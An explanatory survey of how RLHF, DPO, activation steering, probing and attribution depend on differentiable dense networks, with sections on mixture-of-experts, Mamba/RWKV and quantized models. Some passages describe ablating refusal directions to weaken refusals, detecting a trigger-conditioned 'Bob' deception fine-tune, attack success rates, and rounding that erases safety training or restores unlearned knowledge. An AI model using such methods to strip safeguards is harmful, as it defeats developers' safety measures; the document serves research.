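# Which Alignment Techniques Depend on Differentiable, Dense Neural Networks

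## What RLHF, steering, attribution and probing require of a network

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their developers and users intend, and to check whether they do. Most of its current techniques apply to neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, using adjustable numbers called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes text split into tokens (words and pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The number a unit computes for a given input, or the vector a layer computes, is called its activation.

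Researchers developed these techniques on differentiable, dense networks. In a differentiable network, the output has a slope at every point, so calculus gives the effect of a very small change in any weight or activation. In a dense network, every unit and weight helps process every input. Engineers also build networks without these properties, mostly to save memory and energy. Some have weights rounded to sixteen levels, some leave most of their units idle on any given input, and some pass all-or-nothing pulses between units instead of continuous numbers.

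Five families of technique are at issue:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score well under a reward learned from human preferences.
- Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour.
- Representation engineering finds directions in the space of activations that stand for concepts, such as honesty, and uses them to read or change behaviour.
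- Gradient-based attribution estimates how much each input or unit mattered, from the slope of the output with respect to it.
- Probing trains a small classifier to read a property from a model's activations.

Their demands differ a good deal. Steering, for example, needs no slopes at all, and RLHF needs them in only one place.

### RLHF and its relatives

RLHF begins with people comparing pairs of answers. A separate network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give the better answer the higher score, and training then pushes the language model towards high scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective:

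maximise over θ: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from the model, π_θ(y | x) is the probability of that answer under a model with weights θ, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the answer. E is the average over prompts and answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from π_ref, a frozen copy from before this stage of training, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the model may learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

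The expected reward for a prompt is a sum over all possible answers of π_θ(y | x) · r(x, y). Only the probability depends on the weights. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, which gives the policy gradient ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever chooses the outputs):

∇_θ E[ r(x, y) ] = E[ r(x, y) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) ]

A developer samples answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that each answer becomes more probable in proportion to its score. The update uses the score only as a number, so whatever produces it doesn't have to be differentiable. The score can come from a neural reward model, a person pressing a button, or a test suite that returns pass or fail.

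The sampling step doesn't have to be differentiable either. Even an ordinary language model outputs discrete tokens, so sampling them is already non-differentiable, and the policy gradient can be computed without differentiating through that step.

The requirement comes from the log-probability of the answer, which is the sum of log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) over its tokens. Backpropagation computes the slope of that sum with respect to every weight at once. The last operation, which turns raw scores into probabilities, is smooth, but whether any slope reaches a given weight depends on the operations between that weight and the output. If the only path between them passes through a hard threshold, no slope reaches the weight.

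The KL penalty requires nothing more of the network, because both the penalty and the reward model's score are used as numbers that multiply the gradient of the log-probability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual estimate of the penalty as β times the difference between log π_θ and log π_ref, applied at each token of the answer, while the reward model's score is normally applied once, at the end.

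The target of all this training requires no slope and, strictly, no network. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derived the best possible policy under the objective, for any reward function and without assuming any particular form of model:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The derivation is short. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into the minimisation of E[ log(π / π_ref) − r / β ], and this equals KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x), averaged over prompts. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. RLHF therefore aims at a reweighted copy of the old model. With β = 0.5, an answer that scores one point higher than another gains on it by a factor of e², about 7.4.

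Several routes lead towards that reweighted distribution, and they ask for different things. Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves the equation above for the reward, which gives r = β log(π_opt / π_ref) + β log Z(x). It then puts this into the standard model of preferences, where the probability that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l is σ(r_w − r_l), with σ the S-shaped sigmoid function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Z(x) cancels, and what remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly:

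−log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, which makes the code simpler and training steadier. But the reward and sampling steps that DPO removes never had to be differentiable. DPO still needs the gradient of the log-probability, so it can't train a network that policy-gradient methods can't train for lack of that gradient.

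In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n answers from the unchanged model, scores each and returns the one with the highest score. This needs only samples and scores, so it would work on any kind of network. It also limits drift from the original model, since the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16, whatever the reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) belongs to a line of work that analyses this divergence and the associated regret. However, the developer must generate n answers for each one returned, a flawed score still favours answers that exploit the flaw, and anyone who holds the weights can skip the selection because the weights are unchanged. Evolution strategies, which try many random changes to the weights and move towards those that scored well, also need only samples and scores, but they do alter the model.

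### Steering, representation engineering and probes

Activation steering replaces an activation h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α its strength. The commonest recipe for v is a difference of means. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) runs the model on texts that show a concept and on texts that lack or oppose it, 50 of each, and subtracts the average activation on the second group from the average on the first. During generation it adds the scaled vector to the model's activations at every step.

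An earlier version, Activation Addition, used a single pair of prompts and added the resulting vector at the first token position. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of pairs to average out noise and added the vector at every position after the prompt. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still uses that construction as the simpler and better-supported choice.

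This procedure uses only forward runs, a subtraction and an addition, so it needs no gradients from the model. It does assume that the rest of the network responds sensibly to a value it would not have computed by itself, and that a larger α produces more of the effect. Even in ordinary networks, these assumptions hold only roughly. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the addition ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. If two prompts start with components of 1 and 4 along the steering direction, adding 3 leaves them at 4 and 7, and the same α can produce quite different behaviour. A unit that can hold only 0 or 1 has a more basic problem, because it cannot store the result of adding 0.3.

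Zou, Phan and colleagues named representation engineering in *Representation Engineering* (2023), drawing on cognitive neuroscience and applying the approach to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, among other things. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides the approach into reading, which locates a concept in the network, and control, which modifies the internal representation to push the model towards some outcome. Representation engineering analyses the whole population of neurons in a layer, unlike work that analyses networks neuron by neuron.

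A common way to read representations in representation engineering starts with many contrasting pairs of inputs. For each layer, the researcher takes the difference between the two activations in every pair and uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which those differences vary most. The researcher can then project new activations onto that direction to classify them, or add or subtract the direction to control the model. Representation engineering therefore requires the same access to the model as a probe and a steering vector that share one direction.

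The linear probe itself computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where p is the estimated probability that the input has some property, say that a statement is true. Training adjusts w and b to minimise binary cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers. Gradient descent does this job, but the slopes are those of the probe. The model only supplies a table of activations, and any machine whose internal state someone can record will supply one, including a machine whose state consists of zeros and ones.

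Probing and steering can also be combined. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* tests the probe's weight vector w as a steering vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* summarises another method, which trains a separate probe on each attention head (a component that moves information between token positions). It then keeps the heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones and shifts those heads' activations along the mean difference.

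A good probe score proves that the information is present at h, but proving that the network uses it requires an intervention.

### Attribution and patching

The simplest gradient-based attribution multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. This is exactly right for a linear function with no constant term, because the products add up to the output. Text tokens are discrete, so the output has no slope with respect to them. The method instead uses the coordinates of each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the network.

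For curved functions the slope at a single point can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which accumulate the slope along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image or a zero embedding, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f( x′ + t(x − x′) ) / ∂xᵢ dt

Integrated gradients is attractive because it satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions to the inputs sum to the whole change in output, f(x) − f(x′). *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states this property for functions that are differentiable everywhere. Other methods also satisfy the axioms originally chosen for integrated gradients, although the survey repeats the original claim that none do. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that later work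 supplied counterexamples to that claim, and gives four other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

Requiring a network to be strictly differentiable everywhere would exclude a large share of ordinary networks. The ReLU, a very common unit, outputs max(0, z), which has a kink at zero, where the slope is 0 from the left and 1 from the right. In practice, software uses one of these two values as the slope at zero. Integrated gradients still work because the function is continuous, so crossing a kink loses nothing from the total. If the function has a jump, the integral misses it completely, because the slopes on either side don't reflect its height.

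Ablation and activation patching avoid slopes. Ablation removes a part of the network, usually by setting its activation to zero or to an average, and reruns the model. Activation patching replaces an activation a with the activation a′ that the same part had on a different prompt. With M for some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and δ = a′ − a, the effect is

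Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

This is a direct measurement, and it works on any system whose internal values someone can overwrite. It also takes a lot of compute, because every prompt requires a separate intervention for each component (*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, 2026).

Attribution patching replaces the measurement with an estimate from the slope:

Δ ≈ ∇ₐM · δ

One backward pass yields all N estimates. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) analyses their error. The leading term is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, and it comes from the curvature of M along the patch. Bounding the remaining error requires assuming that this curvature does not change too abruptly along the way. The method therefore needs a slope that stays roughly the same over the whole distance δ, which is not small when the patch comes from another prompt.

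How well does this work on the differentiable networks it was made for? The record is mixed:

- *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) plotted estimates against exact effects and found a weak match, with an R² of 0.27 (1 would be perfect). By its reading of the line of best fit, the estimates were about twice too large.
- *AtP* (2024) traced some missed components to saturated attention, where a softmax already puts almost all its weight on one token. There the slope is close to zero although a full-sized patch could change a lot.
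- *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods on networks that control robots. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from none. For one type of change to the instructions the estimate was the largest positive effect of all, and the exact measurement came out negative.

Attribution patching remains useful as a screen. It beat every other low-compute approximation in the *AtP* tests, and several changes can make it more accurate. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) averages the slope over ten points between baseline and activation, as in integrated gradients. *AtP* recomputes the attention softmax exactly and approximates only the steps after it. Others add a curvature term or a few exact patches. Still, these results are a poor baseline for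 applying the method to less conventional networks, because when an attribution fails on a spiking or rounded model, some of the failure may have other causes.

### Three separate assumptions

The phrase "differentiable and dense" runs together three assumptions, and a network can break one while keeping the others.

The policy gradient, DPO, gradient times input, integrated gradients and attribution patching all assume that a usable slope exists. A hard threshold lacks one because its slope is zero almost everywhere, which gives no information about where the threshold lies. A ReLU has a usable slope despite its kink, at least when its input is positive.

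Steering and attribution patching assume that small changes have small effects, which is different from having a nonzero slope. A value rounded to 256 levels, as in an 8-bit number, has zero slope except at the steps, but the steps are so fine that a modest change in the input produces a modest change in the output. A very steep sigmoid has a nonzero slope everywhere, but a tiny change in the input can flip it from one state to the other.

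Probing, steering, representation engineering and patching assume that the unit is active, so that its activation can be read or changed. This assumption fails in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few sub-networks, called experts, and leaves the rest idle. An idle expert has no activation to record, and adding a vector inside it has no effect. Other parts of the model may be entirely smooth.

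The table sets out the access that each technique needs, beyond the ability to run the model on a chosen text.

| Technique | Samples | Log-probabilities | Reading activations | Writing activations | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF by policy gradient | yes | yes | no | no | yes, in the weights |
| DPO | no, uses ready-made pairs | yes | no | no | yes, in the weights |
| Best-of-n | yes | no | no | no | no |
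| Activation steering | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | for control only | no |
| Linear probe | no | no | yes | no | in the probe only |
| Ablation and activation patching | no | often, as the output measure | for patching | yes | no |
| Gradient times input | no | often, as the output measure | input embeddings | no | yes, in the inputs |
| Integrated gradients | no | often, as the output measure | input embeddings | input embeddings | yes, in the inputs |
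| Attribution patching | no | often, as the output measure | yes | no | yes, in the activations |

### A single threshold unit

A single unit is enough to show that the techniques differ. Suppose the unit fires when 2x₁ + x₂ is at least 2, and the output is 3 if it fires and 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1), the sum is 3, so the unit fires.

The true slope with respect to each input is zero, since a tiny change in either leaves the sum well above 2. Ablating x₁ by setting it to zero lowers the sum to 1, so the unit stops firing and the output falls by 3. If x₂ is set to zero instead, the sum is exactly 2, the unit still fires, and the output doesn't change. Attribution patching multiplies the zero slope by the size of the change, so it would miss the effect of x₁ entirely.

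The usual remedy is to replace the threshold with a smooth surrogate, such as the scaled sigmoid 3σ(2x₁ + x₂ − 2). When 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 = 1, the slope of σ is about 0.197, so the gradient is 3 × 0.197 × 2 ≈ 1.18 for x₁ and half that, 0.59, for x₂.

| Method at (1, 1) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, sigmoid surrogate | 1.18 | 0.59 |
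| Integrated gradients from (0, 0), sigmoid surrogate | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0), sigmoid ten times steeper | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The surrogate ranks the inputs correctly but gives x₂ half the credit of x₁, although x₂'s contribution under ablation is zero. A closer approximation doesn't fix this. With a sigmoid ten times steeper, integrated gradients recover the full output of 3 but still split it two to one, because the weights are 2 and 1. Gradient times input gets worse as the approximation improves, with its values falling to about 0.003 and 0.001 as the slope approaches its true value of zero.

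Ablation can be unreliable too. At (0.9, 1) the sum is 2.9 − 0.1 = 2.8, and removing x₂ now leaves 1.8, which is too little. Removing either input lowers the output by 3, and the two effects add up to twice the output. The measurement is exact at each point, but a small change in the input has moved the result for x₂ from irrelevant to indispensable.

Steering also gives odd results. Adding −0.5 to the sum lowers it from 3 to 2.5 and leaves the output at 3. Adding −1.5 lowers the sum to 1.5 and changes the output from 3 to 0. No change to the sum produces an output of 1 or 2. An experimenter who tried only small changes would conclude that the direction has no effect.

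The slope of the unit's output with respect to the weight 2 on x₁ is zero, so a policy gradient would never adjust that weight. The slope with respect to the output value 3 is 1 while the unit fires, so training can adjust that value as usual. In general, training needs a substitute slope only for parameters upstream of a threshold.

Probing is the technique least affected by this unit. If the inputs are always 0 or 1, the unit fires exactly when x₁ is 1, so a probe on its output can recover x₁ without error. If the inputs also vary independently, the probe gives no information about x₂. These results accurately reflect what the unit passes on, and obtaining them requires no surrogate.

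### How common sparse and low-bit models already are

Thresholds of this pure kind are rare in deployed language models, but routing and rounding are more common. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two mixture-of-experts models, the larger with 116.8 billion parameters (individual weights), of which about 5.1 billion are active for any one token. OpenAI rounded the expert weights, over 90% of the total, to 4.25 bits each. The format, MXFP4, stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scale shared by each block of 32 weights. OpenAI did this rounding as part of post-training, the stage in which developers also do most of their alignment work.

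Three months later the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis judged it the new leading open-weight model, meaning a model whose weights anyone can download, and a tester reported that its trillion parameters had been trained at 4-bit precision (InfoQ, 2025). Its successor, Kimi-K2.5, is also a trillion-parameter mixture of experts stored in 4 bits, according to *GSQ* (2026), which compressed most of the expert weights to 2 bits and kept most of the model's reasoning and coding performance.

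The models of 2026 are larger and sparser. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports one model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion (about 3%) are active, and a smaller one with 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. During post-training, DeepSeek trained both with 4-bit expert weights using a straight-through estimator, which rounds the weights in the forward pass and treats the rounding as having slope one in the backward pass. The models run on the real 4-bit weights when they generate answers for reinforcement learning, as they do in deployment.

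Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, that uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. According to the company's announcement (Kimi, 2026), training used 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations from supervised fine-tuning onward, so any later preference training used rounded values throughout.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026. The model scored 337 on an index where the best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and proprietary models had reached its level 93 days earlier. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), on the Chinese news site IT Home, reports that it is a mixture of experts built on Kimi K3 and, like K3, has about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters active. Moonshot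 AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, is tagged 8-bit. In late October, before those weights were released, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 as the top released models.

This evidence covers only open models, because the makers of the strongest proprietary models publish much less about their architecture. The open models are only partly sparse. In the larger gpt-oss model, the attention layers run for every token, although they hold under 1% of the parameters, and every token has activations that pass from layer to layer. A researcher can therefore steer or probe at those points, whichever experts the router picks.

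## A comparison case: dense networks that are not transformers

Researchers developed most of these techniques on transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. Transformers are differentiable and dense, but they also use attention, which combines information from every earlier token using weights recomputed for each new token. When a technique fails on a network that is not dense or not differentiable and also lacks attention, either difference could be the cause. Mamba and RWKV help separate these causes because they are language models without attention over past tokens but are still differentiable and dense. Developers train them by ordinary backpropagation. They therefore meet RLHF's requirement, and research on them concentrates on steering, probing and attribution.

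A transformer's record of past tokens grows with the text. A recurrent model instead keeps a block of numbers of fixed size, called its state, and updates it at each token. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, give the core of Mamba's update as

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the input at token t, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. A_t sets how much of the old state carries over, B_t sets how much of the new input enters, and C_t sets what the layer reads out. If A_t were 0.9 at every step, a token's contribution would shrink to about 35% of its original size after ten more tokens. Mamba computes all three from the current input, so some tokens affect the state for much longer than others. RWKV uses a different recurrence, but its layers, like those of Mamba and transformers, add their outputs to a running vector called the residual stream,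 where most steering and probing happens.

### Steering with the same recipe

In an early test from the research group EleutherAI, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose applied three transformer methods to recurrent networks (RNNs). Their paper, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), has a conference version titled *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (2025). To test steering, they fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and RWKV-v5 7B on chat data. They compared Mamba with BTLM 3B, a transformer with the same pretraining text and chat data, and RWKV with Llama 2 7B.

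The steering method was contrastive activation addition, with vectors computed from multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct. It needed no changes, and in all four models it worked best in the middle layers. Steering had modest effects, changing the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). At the larger size, RWKV responded less than Llama 2 for some behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal. But it responded more predictably, since increasing the steering strength in Llama 2 did not always increase the effect.

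These are best-case figures, because Paulo and colleagues used the layer with the largest effect at each strength. The smaller pair is better evidence about architecture, since RWKV and Llama 2 also differ in training data.

Researchers can also steer a recurrent model through its recurrent state. In "state steering", they compute the usual difference of means from recorded states and add it to the state instead of the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues had expected the compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer than transformers. State steering worked on both recurrent models, and combining it with ordinary steering usually gave a slightly larger effect, but less than the sum of the two. This may be because a vector added to the activations already flows into the state.

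One advantage of state steering is that a change to the state can persist, whereas ordinary steering adds the vector at every token during generation. The researchers made a vector from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it to RWKV's state once, just before the answer. The model then wrote its story about dogs in French. They gave several such examples but no success rate.

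### Reading predictions and hidden knowledge

The tuned lens estimates what the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. Its predecessor, the logit lens, feeds that layer's vector straight into the model's output step. The tuned lens first applies a linear map, trained separately for each layer to match the model's final prediction. The method requires a residual stream but not attention.

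Paulo and colleagues trained lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-v4 3B. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. The lenses did worse in Mamba's early layers, where they tended to return the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba using the same matrix to encode input tokens and score output tokens, a design choice separate from recurrence.

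In the test closest to alignment, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer wrongly when the prompt contained the name Bob and correctly when it contained Alice. They trained linear probes on easy Alice questions and tested whether the probes could recover the truth on hard Bob questions. The table gives the average AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

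| Probe | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM 3B (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive clustering (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The transformer's figure for contrast pairs is the average of the individual task scores in the preprint's appendix. The main table instead gives 0.52, which is apparently the score for one task.

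On average, the probes did slightly better on Mamba, but their scores varied far more by task than by architecture. On both models, most probes scored above 0.95 for sentiment and close to 0.5 for modular arithmetic and squaring.

Mamba did worse on a related test, which tried to detect when the model was answering as Bob. The detector combined the probe outputs from all layers and measured how far each new example lay from normal Alice examples. It scored 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 on the transformer, and it was worse on Mamba with all six probes.

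These results are early and come from small models. Paulo and colleagues did not study circuits (the chains of components that carry out a particular computation) or test gradient-based attribution, but later work has done both.

### Refusal in newer recurrent models

Steering refusal barely worked on Mamba in 2024. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) reports much stronger results on Falcon-Mamba 7B. It also examines whether the model represents harmful requests the same way a transformer does.

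Researchers recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon-Mamba on the same prompts and found the rotation that best aligned the two sets. A rotation can't stretch or bend a space, so it has little freedom to create a match that isn't there. They then applied a probe trained to recognise harmful requests in Llama to Falcon-Mamba through the rotation. On categories of request left out of the fitting, the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.95, the same as one trained on Falcon-Mamba itself. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the score fell to 0.33.

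The direction also affected behaviour. Removing the rotated refusal direction weakened Falcon-Mamba's refusals about as much as removing the model's own refusal direction, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The evidence for RWKV-6 is weaker because removing a random direction from that model also did considerable damage.

To strengthen refusals, Bosco and Srinivasan had to estimate the direction from each layer's output before the layer added it to the residual stream. Amplifying a direction estimated from the stream itself usually made the text break down into repetition. The same happened with transformers, so the problem is not specific to recurrent models. They used the attention output in transformers and the state-space block's output in Mamba. Once they had a good direction, it made no measurable difference whether they added it to the layer's output or to the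 stream. The weak refusal steering of 2024 used vectors from the residual stream, which may partly explain the result, but the models and their training also differ.

Estimating the direction in the right place and applying it only when a probe fired cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 98.0% to 5.0% on Falcon-Mamba, from 98.0% to 14.0% on the transformer Mistral 7B, and from 47.5% to 27.5% on RWKV-6. Returning a fixed refusal whenever the same probe fires is much simpler and works just as well. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence about where refusal is located than as a defence.

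Bosco and Srinivasan also found information in Mamba that a probe can read but that doesn't control refusals. Mamba computes a step size that sets how strongly each token updates its state. A probe on the step size detected harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.95, yet forcing the step size to a constant left refusals unchanged.

### Steering to improve performance

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use "steering" to mean multiplying selected activations by a constant to make the model more capable, rather than adding a vector to change its behaviour. In Mamba-130M, they identified layer 20 as a bottleneck, where information appeared to pass through a narrow set of parameters. They removed parts of that layer one at a time, then multiplied the 435 most important parts by 5 and another 155 by 2. They report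 an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, without tuning for each task.

That figure deserves some caution. The models tested include two modified versions of Mamba. The steering amplifies 590 of the layer's 768 parts, or 77%, so it is not narrowly targeted. The paper's text reports the largest gain, 17.5%, on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, but a later table shows 72.5% accuracy on that test both with and without steering. The work shows that researchers can intervene in a state-space model's activations, but it provides little evidence about steering for alignment.

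### Matching features and a circuit

Mamba has no close counterpart to the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers, so individual neurons are a poor basis for comparing the two architectures. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders instead in *Towards Universality*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. These directions, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular phrase.

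They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features for each layer of Mamba-130M and of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text. They ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activity correlated best with it.

| Comparison with Pythia-160M | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
| A second Pythia, trained from a different random seed | 0.725 |
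| New autoencoders trained on the same Pythia | 0.806 |

Most of the gap between Mamba and a perfect match is therefore not due to architecture. Over 60% of Pythia's features had correlations in Mamba within 0.05 of those in the second Pythia. With 2.8-billion-parameter models, the average correlation between Pythia and Mamba rose to 0.792, compared with 0.847 between two Pythias. RWKV matched less well, at 0.61, or 0.49 when the search started from RWKV's features.

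The best matches were mostly simple features, such as those that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. Complex features often shared a theme but differed in how strongly they responded to particular examples, which lowered the correlation. Wang and colleagues therefore could not identify any feature as unique to one architecture. The method is also least informative about abstract concepts such as honesty, which matter most for alignment.

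They also traced how Mamba completes a repeated pattern. After "Harry Potter said that Harry", a language model should favour "Potter". A transformer does this with an induction circuit, in which one attention head records at "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry". At the second "Harry", another head finds that record and copies "Potter" to the output.

Mamba does much the same with different parts. Before its state update, a short convolution mixes each token with the three before it. Wang and colleagues patched activations along chosen paths and found that the crucial information enters layer 17's state one token late, at "said" in this example. They call this the "off-by-one" pattern and saw signs of it in a second task, but could not explain it. Patching worked without attention heads, but patching the input to the state only at "Potter", as the transformer circuit would suggest,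 would have shown almost no effect.

### New rules for attribution

Attribution needed the most changes. Gradient times input runs on Mamba without modification, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that the credit it assigns to the inputs does not come close to adding up to the model's output. They traced the error to the SiLU activation function, the input-dependent state update, and a gate that multiplies two signals computed from the same input.

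The gate is the easiest to check by hand. Suppose the two signals are x and 2x, so the output is 2x². At x = 3 the output is 18 and the slope is 12, so gradient times input gives 36, twice the correct total. The researchers fix this by treating half of the product as a constant when computing the slope, which brings the total back to 18. For the state update, they treat A_t, B_t and C_t as constants, and for SiLU, which computes x · σ(x), they do the same with σ(x). They then run gradient times input as usual. On Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, they report much better explanations than those from integrated gradients and other standard methods.

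Another approach recovers something like attention from the recurrence. Substituting each state into the next gives

y_t = Σ_{s≤t} C_t (A_t A_{t−1} ⋯ A_{s+1}) B_s x_s

The factor multiplying x_s acts as token t's weight on token s. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) uses these weights to adapt an attribution method designed for transformers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues object that attention weights are often unreliable as explanations, whatever the architecture.

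Of the three faulty components, only the state update is specific to state-space models. Many recent transformers also contain SiLU and multiplicative gates, so gradient times input can go wrong in them for the same reasons. The corrections still rely on a backward pass through the whole network, so they don't help where a hard threshold leaves no usable gradient.

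## Safety training after a model's weights are rounded

Quantization rounds a model's weights without changing its architecture, unlike Mamba and RWKV, which replace the transformer architecture but still use high-precision weights. Developers often release a model with 16-bit weights, and third parties then make 4-bit copies that fit on a laptop or phone. Rounding has no usable gradient, but this doesn't affect RLHF or DPO, which has finished by then. Rounding could still weaken or remove the refusals and other behaviour that the training produced.

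### How rounding can erase an update

Post-training quantization divides each weight matrix into small groups, often of 32, 64 or 128 weights, and rounds each group separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the basic rule for N-bit weights:

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ)

The largest weight in the group sets the step size Δ, and rounding moves every weight to the nearest multiple of Δ. If the largest weight is 0.08, a 4-bit format has a step of 0.08 / 8 = 0.01. A weight of 0.0312 becomes 0.03, an error of −0.0012. Errors normally stay within half a step, which is 0.005 here.

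Suppose safety training raised this weight from 0.0312 to 0.0338. Both values round to 0.03, so the rounded model has the same weight it would have had without the safety training. At 8 bits the step is only 0.000625, so the two values round to 0.03125 and 0.03375, and rounding preserves nearly all of the update.

Rounding can also make a small update larger. Adding the same 0.0026 to a weight of 0.0348 takes it past the midpoint between 0.03 and 0.04, so the rounded weight rises by 0.01, almost four times the intended change. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding steps, about 26% of updates of this size cross a midpoint, and rounding erases the rest.

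Better methods use a small sample of text, called calibration data, to choose the rounded values. GPTQ adjusts the weights layer by layer to compensate for rounding errors, and AWQ rescales them so that the most influential ones lose less precision. Some methods round the activations as well. As Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, most of these methods try to minimise a reconstruction error:

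E = ‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²

Here W is a layer's weight matrix and X holds the activations that enter the layer. This error doesn't directly measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Calibration data is usually ordinary prose with few such requests, and squaring an error removes its sign. Suppose that before rounding, the first word of a refusal scores 0.2 higher than the first word of a compliant answer. One rounded model widens that gap by 0.3 and another narrows it by 0.3. Both changes have a squared error of 0.09, but in the second model the compliant word now scores higher.

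### Unlearned knowledge returns

The clearest evidence that rounding can undo a light update comes from research on unlearning, which is further training meant to stop a model from reproducing particular material, such as private data or copyrighted books. Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Three of the six build on an adaptation of DPO that treats the unwanted text as the worse answer.

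Some of the methods include a term that protects the model's general ability. Models trained with these methods retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. In one case, retention rose from 13% to 89%.

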